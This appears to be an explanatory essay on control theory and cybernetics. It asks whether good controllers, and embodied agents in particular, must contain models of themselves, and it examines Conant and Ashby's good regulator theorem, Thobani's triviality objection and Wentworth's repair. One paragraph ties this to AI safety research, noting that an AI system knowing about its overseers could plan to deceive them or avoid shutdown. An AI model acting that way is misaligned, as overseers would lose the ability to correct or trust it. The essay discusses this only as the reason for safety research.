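# Must a competent controller model itself? The good regulator theorem, the internal model principle and efference copy

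## Controllers, models and what a self-model could be

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how one device can hold another in a wanted condition. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, studies regulation in both machines and animals. Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers cite theorems from both fields to support the claim that anything that controls well must contain a model of what it controls. Neuroscientists have added evidence that animals predict the sensory effects of their own movements. Together, this work seems to imply that a robot, or any other agent with a body, must contain a model of itself. Whether it does imply this depends on what "model" and "itself" mean, and writers use both words in several ways.

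### The control loop

A household furnace under a thermostat is the usual first example. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a house on a day when the outside temperature stays at 50°F. At six in the morning the thermostat's setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F. A sensor measures the room temperature, which is below the setting, so the thermostat opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, and the room warms to slightly above 65°F, when the thermostat shuts off the gas. The room then cools to a little below 65°F and the cycle repeats.

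In a heated house, the thermostat is the *controller*, or *regulator*, the part of a system that chooses actions to keep something within wanted limits. The house and its furnace are the *plant*, the thing being controlled, and the thermostat's setting is the *target*. Heat leaking through the walls is a *disturbance*, an influence that pushes the plant away from its target and that the controller does not choose. The weather drives this heat loss. Control theorists call such a process, outside both the plant and the controller, the *exosystem*. In other problems, the exosystem generates a moving target instead of a disturbance. *Feedback* is the return of the measured result to the controller.

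Feedback lets a controller work with very little information about its plant, as the same chapter shows with a car's cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade reduces the speed by 5 mph. A controller without feedback sets the throttle, in degrees, to a tenth of the desired speed. If that speed is 65 mph, the hill slows the car to 60. If the engine gives only 9 mph per degree, the car reaches only 58.5 mph on the flat. A feedback controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the difference between the desired and measured speeds. The designer chooses this factor of ten independently of the engine's 10 mph per degree. On the flat, the car settles at 100/101 of 65 mph, or about 64.4 mph, and the hill slows it by a further 5/101 mph. With the weaker engine, it still reaches about 64.3 mph on the flat. However, reacting too strongly can make a system unstable,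 as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the loudspeaker squeals.

A robot arm has to bring its gripper to a cup. The controller is a program that reads the joint angles and sends currents to the motors. The target is the cup's position, and a knock from a passer-by is a disturbance. The plant is the robot's body, made up of motors, gears and rigid links. Unlike a thermostat's plant, which is a house, the arm's plant is part of the robot, so "a model of the controlled system" and "a model of oneself" begin to overlap.

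Whether a model of a robot arm's links counts as a self-model depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. *Agents and Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, defines an agent as a body plus a controller, so a model of the links is a model of part of the agent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually draw the boundary further in, counting motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. By that definition, the same stored link lengths are information about the environment.

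### From controlling a body to modelling oneself

The argument under examination runs as follows.

1. To control a system well, a controller must have a model of that system.
2. An embodied agent controls its own body.
3. So an embodied agent that controls well must have a model of itself.
4. So nobody can build a competent agent that lacks a self-model.

Two mathematical results, the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, are meant to support step 1. Conant and Ashby (1970) presented the first, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, as proof that model-making is a necessary part of regulation. The control theorists Francis and Wonham formulated the second in 1976. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who rely on one or both, including one who does so in a paper of advice for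 new graduate students in robot learning.

Research on animals bears on steps 2 and 3. Its central idea is the *efference copy*, a copy of a motor command sent to the parts of the nervous system that process sensation. If animals use these copies to predict what they are about to feel, then some good controllers of bodies keep information about their own activity. None of the three literatures deals directly with step 4, which generalizes from agents with bodies to all competent agents, and from a model of the body to self-models in general.

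Graziano and Webb (2015) argue this way in *The attention schema theory*, starting from the engineering principle that a controller works better with a simplified model of what it controls. The brain controls its own attention, meaning the competition among signals for its processing resources. They propose that it therefore builds a model of attention, much as it builds a model of the body, and that this model is what people report as awareness. *Illusionism Big and Small*, a later paper on the same theory, argues that the brain may need a model of attention just as it needs a model of the arm to help control it. But Graziano and Webb's premise is weaker than step 1, because they claim only that a model improves control, which leaves open whether control is possible without one. They allow that a person could learn to grasp an object by trying out muscle forces and repeating the ones that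 succeed.

Pivovarov (2026) bases *TEVSER*, a speculative theory of consciousness, on the good regulator theorem. He treats a living thing as a collection of regulators, each of which keeps some internal variable steady and so, by the theorem, has a model of that variable. He defines the complete set of these models as the organism's self-representation. Even a single cell then has a self-representation, largely because of how he defines the term, although he adds that at this level it implies no experience of any kind.

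Other authors have started from similar premises and reached a different conclusion about what is modelled. Conant and Ashby drew the corollary that the brain must model its *environment*. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also arrive at a model of the environment in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, even for an organism that regulates its own body temperature. A premise about regulation therefore does not establish, without further argument, what the model represents.

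Step 4 matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build capable systems that have no self-model. They reason that a system with no information about its training, its overseers or its own continued operation has little basis for planning to deceive those overseers or avoid shutdown. If step 4 is true, such a system will either perform badly or acquire a self-model even though its designers tried to prevent it.

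### Five things a self-model could be about

The robot arm's controller could hold at least five kinds of information that someone might call a model of itself.

A *body model* is information about how the agent's own body responds to commands. For the arm, this includes the length of the forearm link and the force that a given current produces at the elbow. It changes slowly through wear, or when the gripper picks up a hammer, effectively lengthening the arm. Human body models also adjust to objects that extend the body. Graziano and Webb mention women who wore feathered hats and learned to get into cars without hitting the feathers.

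A *body-state estimate* is information about where the body is and what it is doing now, for example that the elbow is at 70 degrees and opening at 10 degrees a second. If a joint sensor failed, the arm could lose this estimate but keep its body model. Something similar happens to a person whose arm is numb and hidden from view. Graziano and Webb write that such a person has trouble moving the arm accurately and even holding it in one place. Psychologists tend to use "body schema" for both the body's shape and its present position, but an engineer would store the two separately and update them at very different rates.

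A *command record* is information about which commands the agent has recently issued. The arm's controller might record that it has been driving the elbow motor at half power for the last fifth of a second. It could keep this record without storing the forearm's length, and the record doesn't specify what the controller will do next.

A *policy model* is information from which an agent could predict its own future choices. Every controller has a *policy*, the rule that turns its observations, and any goal it is given, into actions. But a controller can follow its policy without predicting what it will do. A robot arm that computes each motor current from the latest joint reading never has to work out what it would do in another situation. A controller uses a policy model if, for example, it decides whether to lift a full cup by first predicting that, if the cup began to tip, it would set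 it down on the left, where there is no room.

Finally, *knowledge of being an AI* is information that one is a trained artefact with developers, a training process and overseers. The arm's controller would have this knowledge if it held the information that a company trained it in simulation and that an operator reads its logs and can replace it.

Recent papers use "self-model" for very different items in this list. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes an early case of self-modelling in which a robot inferred the shape of its own body and used the result to recover from damage. It then calls for a "self-model" that spans an agent's identity, goals, authority and social role. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey, discusses a robot that can "self-model" in the sense of predicting the consequences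 of its own actions. A few lines later it discusses "self-cognition" in language models, which includes their ability to identify themselves as AI models.

A system can easily have some of these abilities without the others. A factory arm may store its link lengths, joint angles and recent commands but nothing about its manufacturer, while a language model can describe its developer at length but has no body to model. A controller that reaches for a cup has an obvious use for a body model, an estimate of its body's state and perhaps a record of its commands. Safety researchers worry mainly about a system's knowledge that it is an AI, and to some extent about policy models. It takes a separate argument to show that a controller needs either of these.

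### Four senses of "has a model"

Knowing what a model is about doesn't settle what it takes for a controller to have one. The thermostat is simple enough to show how the possible answers differ. Suppose it reads the temperature once a minute, turning the furnace on below 65°F and off at 65°F or above. Suppose also that the room warms whenever the furnace is on, cools whenever it is off, and changes by less than a degree between readings.

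A controller has a *matching model* if its states or actions are a simplified image of the other system's states. This is roughly Conant and Ashby's sense, in which a mapping takes the system's actions to the regulator's. The thermostat has a matching model because every room temperature corresponds to either "on" or "off", so its two states form a very coarse picture of the room. The standard is low because a mapping may discard almost everything about the system.

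Virgo and colleagues say that a controller has an *attributed model* if an observer can consistently read its states as beliefs about the other system. Suppose an observer reads a thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the room is between 64 and 65 degrees, and its "off" state as the belief that the room is between 65 and 66. If the furnace is off and the next reading is 64.6, the thermostat switches on. A person who saw the same reading and then forgot the exact figure could also believe that the room is between 64 and 65 degrees. The beliefs are consistent in this way for every reading that can occur once the room is between 64 and 66 degrees, so the thermostat has an attributed model. Virgo and colleagues insist that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device, and that a different observer could assign different ones.

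A controller has a *recoverable model* if the other system's behaviour can be computed from the controller's choices. The thermostat fails this test. An engineer who tested it on a workbench, away from the house, could feed it any reading and find out that it switches at 65. But she couldn't learn how fast the house warms, because the same thermostat would work in a stone cottage or an insulated flat.

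The result is different if her heating controller accepts deadlines and reliably meets them. She sets it to reach 65 degrees by seven o'clock. When she feeds it a reading of 55, it lights the furnace at six, and when she feeds it 60, it waits until half past. She can work out that the house warms by ten degrees an hour without having seen it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a far more general result of this kind for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals in sequence.

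Even the deadline controller may lack a *used model*, an internal part with which the controller makes predictions that it then acts on. Its installer might have found the right starting times by trial and error and entered them as a table. Another device might contain a small simulation of the house, run it once for "light now" and once for "wait ten minutes", and pick the better outcome. The two devices could behave identically. Thobani argues that something should be called a model only if an agent can use its variables to make predictions about the target system, which would include the simulation but not the table.

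The same difference applies to the arm. Suppose a trained neural network, shown cups at many distances, always chooses joint angles that bring the gripper to the cup. An engineer could calculate the length of the forearm from those choices, so the network has a recoverable body model. But she would have to look inside the network to find out whether any part of it predicts how the arm will move.

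## The good regulator theorem

By 1970 researchers were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres, mostly in the hope that a model would help. A sceptical sponsor could still object that modelling was a waste of time. Conant and Ashby wanted to answer this objection by proving that no regulator, whether a control tower or a brain, can do its job well without a model. Their paper is still discussed, and Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, connects it with later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory. The proof is short and correct, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests.

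### Systems, regulators and outcomes

Conant and Ashby took their description of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and illustrated it with an airport. The control tower is the regulator, and *R* is the set of events that can occur in it. *S* is the set of events in the rest of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and how much fuel they have. *D* is the set of disturbances, such as snow or a mechanical emergency. Disturbances act on the system, and the regulator has to get information about them somehow. A function ψ assigns each pair of events, r in the regulator and s in the system, one outcome z = ψ(r, s), such as a safe landing or a collision. *Z* is the set of all outcomes.

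Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by the *entropy* of the outcome, rather than by whether the outcome stays within a set of good ones or how far it typically strays from a target. They chose entropy because it also works when an observer can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawl.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as

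H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits. Shannon also noted that entropy rises when two probabilities become more nearly equal while their sum stays the same. Conant and Ashby's proof uses this fact in reverse: pushing two unequal probabilities further apart lowers the entropy.

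Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, is as low as possible. Under this definition, any constant outcome is optimal, whatever its value. A thermostat that held a house at exactly 30°F all winter would count as a better regulator than one that let it drift between 64 and 66°F. Someone still has to choose the target, and the proof doesn't use the set of good outcomes.

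### The proof

The proof assumes a fixed probability p(s) for each system event s. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability p(r|s) of each action r when s occurs. The rule can fix one action for each event or allow several, chosen at random. The rule, p(s) and ψ together determine the probability of each outcome, and therefore H(Z). A regulator is *optimal* if no other rule gives a lower H(Z).

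Conant and Ashby first prove a lemma. If an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same system state, both actions must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state action r1 led to outcome z1 and action r2 led to a different outcome z2, where z1 is at least as probable overall as z2. The regulator could then take r1 slightly more often in that state and r2 slightly less often. This would make z1 more probable and z2 less probable by the same amount, which would lower the entropy of the outcomes. But an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible, so the two actions must lead to the same outcome.

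By the lemma, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore pick any one of them and take it every time without changing the outcomes, so it remains optimal. Doing this for every state removes all the randomness and leaves exactly one action for each state. Conant and Ashby write this mapping from states to actions as h: S → R.

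Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator produces actions related to the system's states by a mapping of this kind. "Simplest" means only that the regulator has no leftover randomness, so it could still have a million parts. They call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's own events "as seen through a mapping". In the terms introduced earlier, the theorem concerns matching models.

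### Three states and two actions

A small example shows how little a matching model may contain. The system has three states, the regulator has two actions, and the outcome is either a or b.

| System state | Probability | Outcome if the regulator plays r1 | Outcome if it plays r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1/2 | a | b |
| s2 | 1/4 | b | a |
| s3 | 1/4 | a | a |

A regulator that always plays r1 gets outcome a three-quarters of the time and b the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Always playing r2 is worse, because a and b become equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit.

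If the regulator now plays r1 in s1 and s3 but tosses a fair coin between r1 and r2 in s2, outcome b occurs only when the system is in s2 and the regulator plays r1. This happens one time in eight, so the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. The lemma implies that a better regulator exists, since the two actions lead to different outcomes in s2. If the regulator plays r2 there three times in four, the entropy drops to 0.34 bits. If it always plays r2 there, every outcome is a and the entropy is zero.

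This last regulator maps s1 to r1, s2 to r2 and s3 to r1, so an observer who saw only its actions could not tell s1 from s3. The two states share an action because r1 happens to work in both, not because anything in the table makes the states themselves similar.

The map r1, r2, r2 also has an entropy of zero, but it groups s3 with s2 instead. Both maps are simplest optimal regulators, so both are models of the same system by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though they group its states differently. A third regulator could toss a coin to choose its action in s3, where either action gives outcome a. It would be as successful as the other two, but it would not be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense because it has no single action for s3.

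The theorem makes a designer's search easier, because there are infinitely many ways to randomise between r1 and r2 but only eight maps from three states to two actions. Two of the eight give an outcome entropy of zero, four give 0.81 bits and two give 1 bit. Conant and Ashby also allow the frequencies of the states to change slowly. The best map may then change too, and they call the result a time-varying model. In this example the regulator would not need to change its map, because r1, r2, r1 always produces outcome a, however often each state occurs.

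If one entry in the table is changed so that r1 also gives a in s2, a regulator that always plays r1 has an entropy of zero. It maps every state to the same action, which is a valid mapping, so it counts as a model of the system. Yet its actions carry no information about the system, and it would need no sensor. A brick that holds a door open in every wind is a regulator of this type, and by the same standard it is a model of the wind. Such cases motivate Thobani's worry about triviality.

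### The title and the proof

The word "Every" in the title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, overstates the theorem. The regulator that tosses a coin in s3 is optimal but is not a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this in their first comment on the proof, where they call all such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues therefore conclude that the theorem does not strictly show what its title claims, even in its own terms.

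The word "good" is also too broad, since the proof covers only optimal regulators. Suppose a regulator follows the map r1, r2, r1 but plays the wrong action in s2 one time in a hundred. The entropy is about 0.025 bits, which most engineers would accept. But the theorem does not apply to this regulator, because the theorem's conclusion does not weaken gradually as performance falls short of the optimum. A version for nearly optimal regulators would need a different proof.

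A less obvious gap is that the paper changes what the regulator can sense. At the start, the regulator receives information about the disturbances, but in the proof its rule is p(r|s), which makes its action depend directly on the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby have replaced one problem with another and given the regulator perfect knowledge of the system without mentioning it. A model seems most useful when a controller has to work out the system's state from sensors that may be noisy or incomplete, as real controllers do, but the proof assumes the state is already known.

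Suppose that the regulator's sensor in the three-state example cannot distinguish s1 from s2. The regulator can then no longer play r1 in one and r2 in the other, and the best it can achieve with the original table is 0.81 bits, by always playing r1. The proof does not apply to this regulator, because the proof compares regulators that can respond differently to every state. Wentworth repairs the argument for regulators with limited information, but his repairs change what the theorem is about.

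A regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state can easily meet the standard for being a model. Wentworth points out that it could simply copy its input to its output. Its output would then be a function of the system's state, however complicated the system was, so even a length of wire would qualify as a model.

Conant and Ashby overstate the result again in their abstract, where they write that a regulator which is both as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system. An isomorphism normally pairs the elements of two structures one to one, so that either can stand in for the other without loss. But the mapping in the theorem can be many-to-one, as r1, r2, r1 is, or can send every state to the same action. Conant and Ashby add that the modelling is stronger when the system and the regulator both respond to the same disturbance, but the relation they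 give for this case is again a mapping from the system's responses to the regulator's, and it can merge just as many states.

Conant and Ashby had looked hard for a better definition of a model. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that is right only about the connections, and they found no natural boundary between models and other things. They also considered a definition for machines that change over time, which counts one machine as a simplified image of another if corresponding inputs take both through corresponding states to corresponding outputs. A regulator that met this standard would pass through a simplified version of the system's own history, and an engineer could run it to predict what the system would do next. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator must meet this standard, because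 h links a state to an action at a single moment and the proof doesn't involve how one state leads to another. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that, with so many definitions available, an author might seem able to make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions.

The proof also leaves open what is inside the regulator, because it concerns only which action goes with which state. A regulator could produce the map r1, r2, r1 from a printed table, a detailed simulation of the system or wiring that an engineer adjusted until it worked. Conant and Ashby nevertheless conclude in their discussion that success implies that someone has built a sufficiently similar model, deliberately or in the course of improving the regulator. This is true if "model" means a mapping from states to actions, but it gives no reason to expect a used model inside the regulator.

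Many later writers have made the claim stronger by changing a verb. In Conant and Ashby's title, a regulator must *be* a model. Pivovarov writes that it must *contain* one, which suggests a separate, identifiable component. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for a mind, also uses "contain". It rejects the theorem as evidence for machine consciousness, on the grounds that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature and nobody thinks it conscious. But it accepts that regulation requires internal models, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved. Researchers who study neural networks have been more cautious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats the theorem as an inspiration for defining a model, but finds it of little direct use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely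 to hold in real-world settings.

### Feedback and the brain

Conant and Ashby call regulation by error, the kind of control that needs the least modelling, "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They contrast it with regulation that responds to the causes of errors, and illustrate the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production, but only after the blood has cooled. If an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the brain's temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces extra heat before any error occurs. Conant and Ashby infer that the error-driven reflex normally serves only as a reserve.

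Their reason is that an error-driven regulator can never bring the entropy of the outcome to zero, because it can detect a disturbance only when the outcome varies. The better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it gets about the disturbance. Even the feedback controllers that Francis and Wonham studied take time to cancel a persistent disturbance completely.

Zero entropy is a strict standard, though. The cruise control described earlier loses almost no speed on a hill without measuring the slope. To do better by responding to the slope itself, a controller would need a slope sensor and accurate figures for how much the hill slows the car and how much the throttle speeds it up.

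Conant and Ashby maintain that the theorem applies to both kinds of regulator, but it adds little in the case of feedback. A thermostat's setting of "on" or "off" is a function of the room's temperature because the thermostat measures that temperature, and no theorem is needed to show this.

They draw more ambitious conclusions about the brain, writing that the theorem provides the foundation for a "theoretical neurology". They explain that two centuries earlier, people assumed that whatever the heart did was right, whereas a modern hydraulic engineer knows what a pump should do and can measure how efficiently the heart does it. Similarly, scientists who know that a regulator must model what it regulates can measure how efficiently the brain does so. They consider it settled that the brain models its environment, saying that "it must".

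They do attach the condition that the brain must meet the theorem's qualifications, which means being an optimal regulator, free of unnecessary randomness and with full access to the state of what it regulates. They offer no evidence that any brain comes close to this. According to the abstract, the brain must also form its models "in learning", but the proof compares finished regulators and contains no learning process. Brains may well build rich models of their surroundings, and there are other reasons to think that they do, but the theorem would still be true if they did not.

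### The hunter and the pheasant

The argument that an embodied agent must model itself relies on this theorem, so it matters where the agent's body falls among the sets R, S and D. Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant shows where. The disturbances, D, include the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture at that moment. S consists of all the variables in the dynamics of the bird and the gun, except those in the hunter's brain. The variables in his brain make up the regulator, R, and regulation succeeds if the shot hits the bird.

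The hunter therefore appears in all three sets. His brain is the regulator, his posture is a disturbance, and the gun, presumably along with the arms that swing it, is part of the system. If the theorem's conditions hold, events in the best and simplest brain are a function of events in the bird and the gun. This gives the brain, at most, a matching model of where the gun is pointing and what the bird is doing. For the hunter's own body, that is a weak form of body-state estimate, and even that may be missing, because the optimal map could ignore the arms if one action worked for every arm position.

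A body model would contain facts such as the weight of the gun or the length of the hunter's reach, which stay the same from shot to shot. In the formalism, these facts help to determine ψ, the function that turns a brain event and a state of bird and gun into a hit or a miss. The best map depends on ψ, as the change to the three-state table showed. But a regulator can follow the best map without representing ψ, just as the earlier heating controller could follow a table of starting times without representing the house. If the hunter used a heavier gun on some days, one could count its weight among the varying events in S. The theorem would then cover the weight, but only in the same weak sense.

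The theorem is also hard to apply to a moving body, because its proof keeps the probabilities of the system's states fixed while it alters the regulator. This may be reasonable for a single shot, with the bird and the hunter's stance given. Over a longer movement, though, an arm's position depends on the commands the controller has already sent, so changing the controller would change how often each position occurs. Conant and Ashby say that their scheme extends to regulation with memory if one defines the sets suitably. For an arm, S would have to contain only things the controller cannot influence, such as the starting posture and any later knocks. This would exclude the controller's own past commands, so the theorem gives no argument that the controller needs a record of them.

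The theorem also provides no argument for a policy model. The mapping runs from the system to the regulator, and nothing in the proof describes a regulator that represents its own rule or predicts its own choices. Including the regulator's events in S would not give this result. The proof would fail, because changing the regulator would change the probabilities that the proof holds fixed. Even if the proof worked, the conclusion would be trivial, since any set of events is a function of itself.

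The boundary between regulator and system can lie inside the brain, as it does in Graziano and Webb's argument about attention. In Conant and Ashby's scheme, attention would then belong to S, and whatever directs attention would be the regulator. The theorem could support at most a match between the two, which would leave the directing process itself without a model. Graziano and Webb also suggest that a model of attention could help people predict their own behaviour. Someone on a diet, for example, may know better than to stand beside the dessert tray all evening. That would be part of a policy model, but they mention it as a possible use separate from the control of attention.

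In Pivovarov's theory, an organism's self-representation is made up of models, none of which has to be about the regulator that holds it. He also insists that this self-representation exists within the organism and is not just an outside observer's description. Conant and Ashby's proof cannot support this second claim, because an observer could write down the mapping it guarantees by listing the system's states beside the regulator's actions, whether or not anything in the organism uses that mapping.

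## Stronger versions of the theorem and the charge of triviality

Thobani published his objection in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2024. He imagines a golfer on a green sloped so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle of the putter. Every regulator is then optimal, and the simplest keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. Like the brick that holds a door open, the fixed putter counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition.

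A defender could reply that the definition is old and loose, and that a stricter one would exclude constants. Thobani therefore also attacks the stricter definition that comes with the internal model principle. Under that definition, a controller has a model if each state of the exosystem corresponds to a different state of the controller, and if the controller's present state determines its next one. The putter does not meet this definition, but a bicycle's suspension spring can. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length. To make the spring meet the second condition, Thobani supposes that each change in the ground's height is half the one before, until the changes are very small and stop. The spring's length and its latest change then determine its next length. Yet the spring predicts nothing, since it carries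 no information about the terrain ahead once the wheel leaves the ground.

One could tighten the definition again by requiring that the exosystem stop influencing the controller once regulation is going well. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach; if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock also emits radiation in a regular pattern, which serves as a clock. The rock's location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and the radiation shows how much time has passed, so together they determine the height of the present wave. If one groups the rock's states by the wave height that accompanies them, the rock's current group will always correspond to the height of the present wave.

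Thobani argues that a person could use the rock to predict the waves only if she could tell which group of states the rock was in without looking at the sea, and that each group is an infinitely long list because the clock never repeats a state. This argument works better for complicated waves than for his own example, where she would only have to check whether the number of ticks was odd or even. Even then, the model would be hers, because the rock does nothing with it.

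According to Thobani, all three cases lack a used model, which is roughly one whose predictions help an agent succeed at a task. He suggests that a model may also have to run for a while without input from its target, as when someone imagines the result of an action before taking it. He does not deny that controllers have such models, and he hopes for a new theorem stating when they need one. Wentworth had proposed a candidate for such a theorem three years earlier.

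### Memory for an unknown task

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the 1970 argument in stages. He first gives the regulator observations instead of direct access to the system's state, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each observation determines a *posterior*, the probability of each system state given that observation. Two observations with the same posterior give the regulator the same decision problem, so it has no reason to respond to them differently. The simplest optimal regulator therefore chooses its action as a function of the posterior.

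This handles noisy and incomplete sensors, but it does not answer Thobani's objection. A regulator could map observations directly to actions without computing a posterior. As Wentworth points out, the result so far shows only that such a regulator is *equivalent* to one that computes a posterior.

His next stage gives the regulator a memory. The regulator makes a first observation, stores something in memory and then loses access to the observation. A second observation determines which task it has to perform, and it uses that observation and its memory to choose an action.

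Suppose a robot photographs a shelf and its camera then switches off. The photograph makes it 60% likely that a cup is on the left, 30% that it is in the middle and 10% that it is on the right. If the robot's only possible task is to reach once for the cup, it only needs to remember "left". It could store the same memory after a photograph that gave 70%, 20% and 10%. But suppose the robot might instead have to accept or refuse a bet that costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if the cup is on the left. It should refuse at 60% and accept at 70%, so the two photographs must leave different memories. If the robot might face a bet at any price on any position, every difference between two posteriors matters for some task.

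Wentworth's proof has the same structure. A strategy here specifies a response to each possible second observation. If two first observations give the same posterior, they have the same best strategy (Wentworth assumes, for simplicity, that it is unique), so a memory that distinguished them would hold unnecessary information. If the posteriors differ, some task has a different best response under each, so a memory that did not distinguish the observations would sometimes lead to a worse response. An optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory therefore distinguishes two first observations exactly when their posteriors differ. Its memory holds only the posterior, though the encoding can vary.

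The argument has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to keep what it needs until it acts.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without performing worse.
4. The later information can select many different tasks. For any two different posteriors, at least one task must have different best responses.

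This repair comes closest to satisfying Thobani. The memory is inside the regulator, it outlasts the observation, and the regulator's success depends on it. But the robot could store the posterior as an arbitrary number, such as 17, and look up that number and the task in a table to find its action. This procedure need not involve any prediction. The memory also concerns only the state of the shelf. How a cup slides when the gripper pushes it affects which action is best, but the table's entries can reflect this without the robot representing it.

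The first and third conditions are hard to meet in practice. A robot with plenty of storage could keep the whole photograph and perform just as well. One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. That may well be true, but training doesn't guarantee optimal decisions or the smallest possible memory, and the proof doesn't cover networks that only come close to them.

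Wentworth's result implies that an agent needs a self-model if the "system" includes the agent's body and some possible task depends on it. For example, if a collision may have bent a robot's forearm and the robot may later have to reach for something at the edge of its range, its memory must hold the probabilities of different forearm lengths, which is a body model. If its joint sensors might fail before it acts, its memory must also hold an estimate of its body's state. It doesn't need a separate record of its past commands, because it can discard them once it has worked out what they imply about the system.

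By the same reasoning, an agent would need a model of its own policy, or knowledge that it is an AI, only if these were part of the uncertain state and the best response to some task depended on them. For example, a robot might have to bet on its own future choices. If an agent's possible tasks all lie in one technical field, the argument may even favor leaving such knowledge out. The third condition excludes everything that no task requires, so a minimal memory would contain nothing about developers or overseers unless those facts affected the agent's tasks.

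### What a bit of observation can buy

Wentworth's theorem, like Conant and Ashby's, covers only optimal regulators. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that applies to good and bad controllers alike. They compared *open-loop* controllers, which act without observing the system, with *closed-loop* controllers, whose actions depend on its state. Their bound is

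ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

X is the system's state before the controller acts, and C is the controller's action. ΔH(closed) is the amount by which a closed-loop controller lowers the entropy of the system's state. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve, whatever the probabilities of the starting states. The last term is the *mutual information* between state and action,

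I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who learns the action. If the action is unrelated to the state, the mutual information is zero. The bound means that each bit of information the controller gathers can lower the entropy by at most one bit beyond ΔH(open).

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the system is a single binary digit. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. The controller can leave the digit alone or flip it. Neither action lowers the entropy if the controller cannot observe the digit, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that reads the digit and flips it whenever it is 1 always ends with 0, which lowers the entropy by 1 bit. Its action reveals the original digit, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit, and the two sides of the bound are equal.

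The second paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds an unreliable sensor. If the sensor misreads the digit one time in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. The controller then leaves a 0 nine times in ten, so the final entropy is 0.47 bits and the reduction is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information. If the controller had an action that set the digit to 0 regardless of its value, it would not need to observe the digit.

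The second paper's proof considers one action at a time. Whenever a closed-loop controller takes a particular action, it does to the system exactly what an open-loop controller would do if it always took that action. The only difference is that the closed-loop controller takes the action in selected states, which have their own probabilities. On those states, it cannot lower the entropy by more than ΔH(open). Averaging over all the actions gives

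H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open),

where X′ is the state afterwards. Learning the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C). Replacing H(X′|C) with H(X′) and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound.

The selected states can have any probabilities, so ΔH(open) must be the best result from any starting point. *Proof Explained*, an online tutorial on the theorem, illustrates this with a game in which the system is a string of five binary digits that the controller has to guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose that only two strings are possible at the start and that they are equally likely. A controller that observes the string uses 1 bit of information and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A controller that has to guess is wrong half the time,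 which raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. One bit of observation therefore improves the result by 3.5 bits, which would violate the bound if ΔH(open) were measured from the same starting point. The bound holds because a blind controller that started with only one possible string would leave the entropy at zero, so ΔH(open) is zero.

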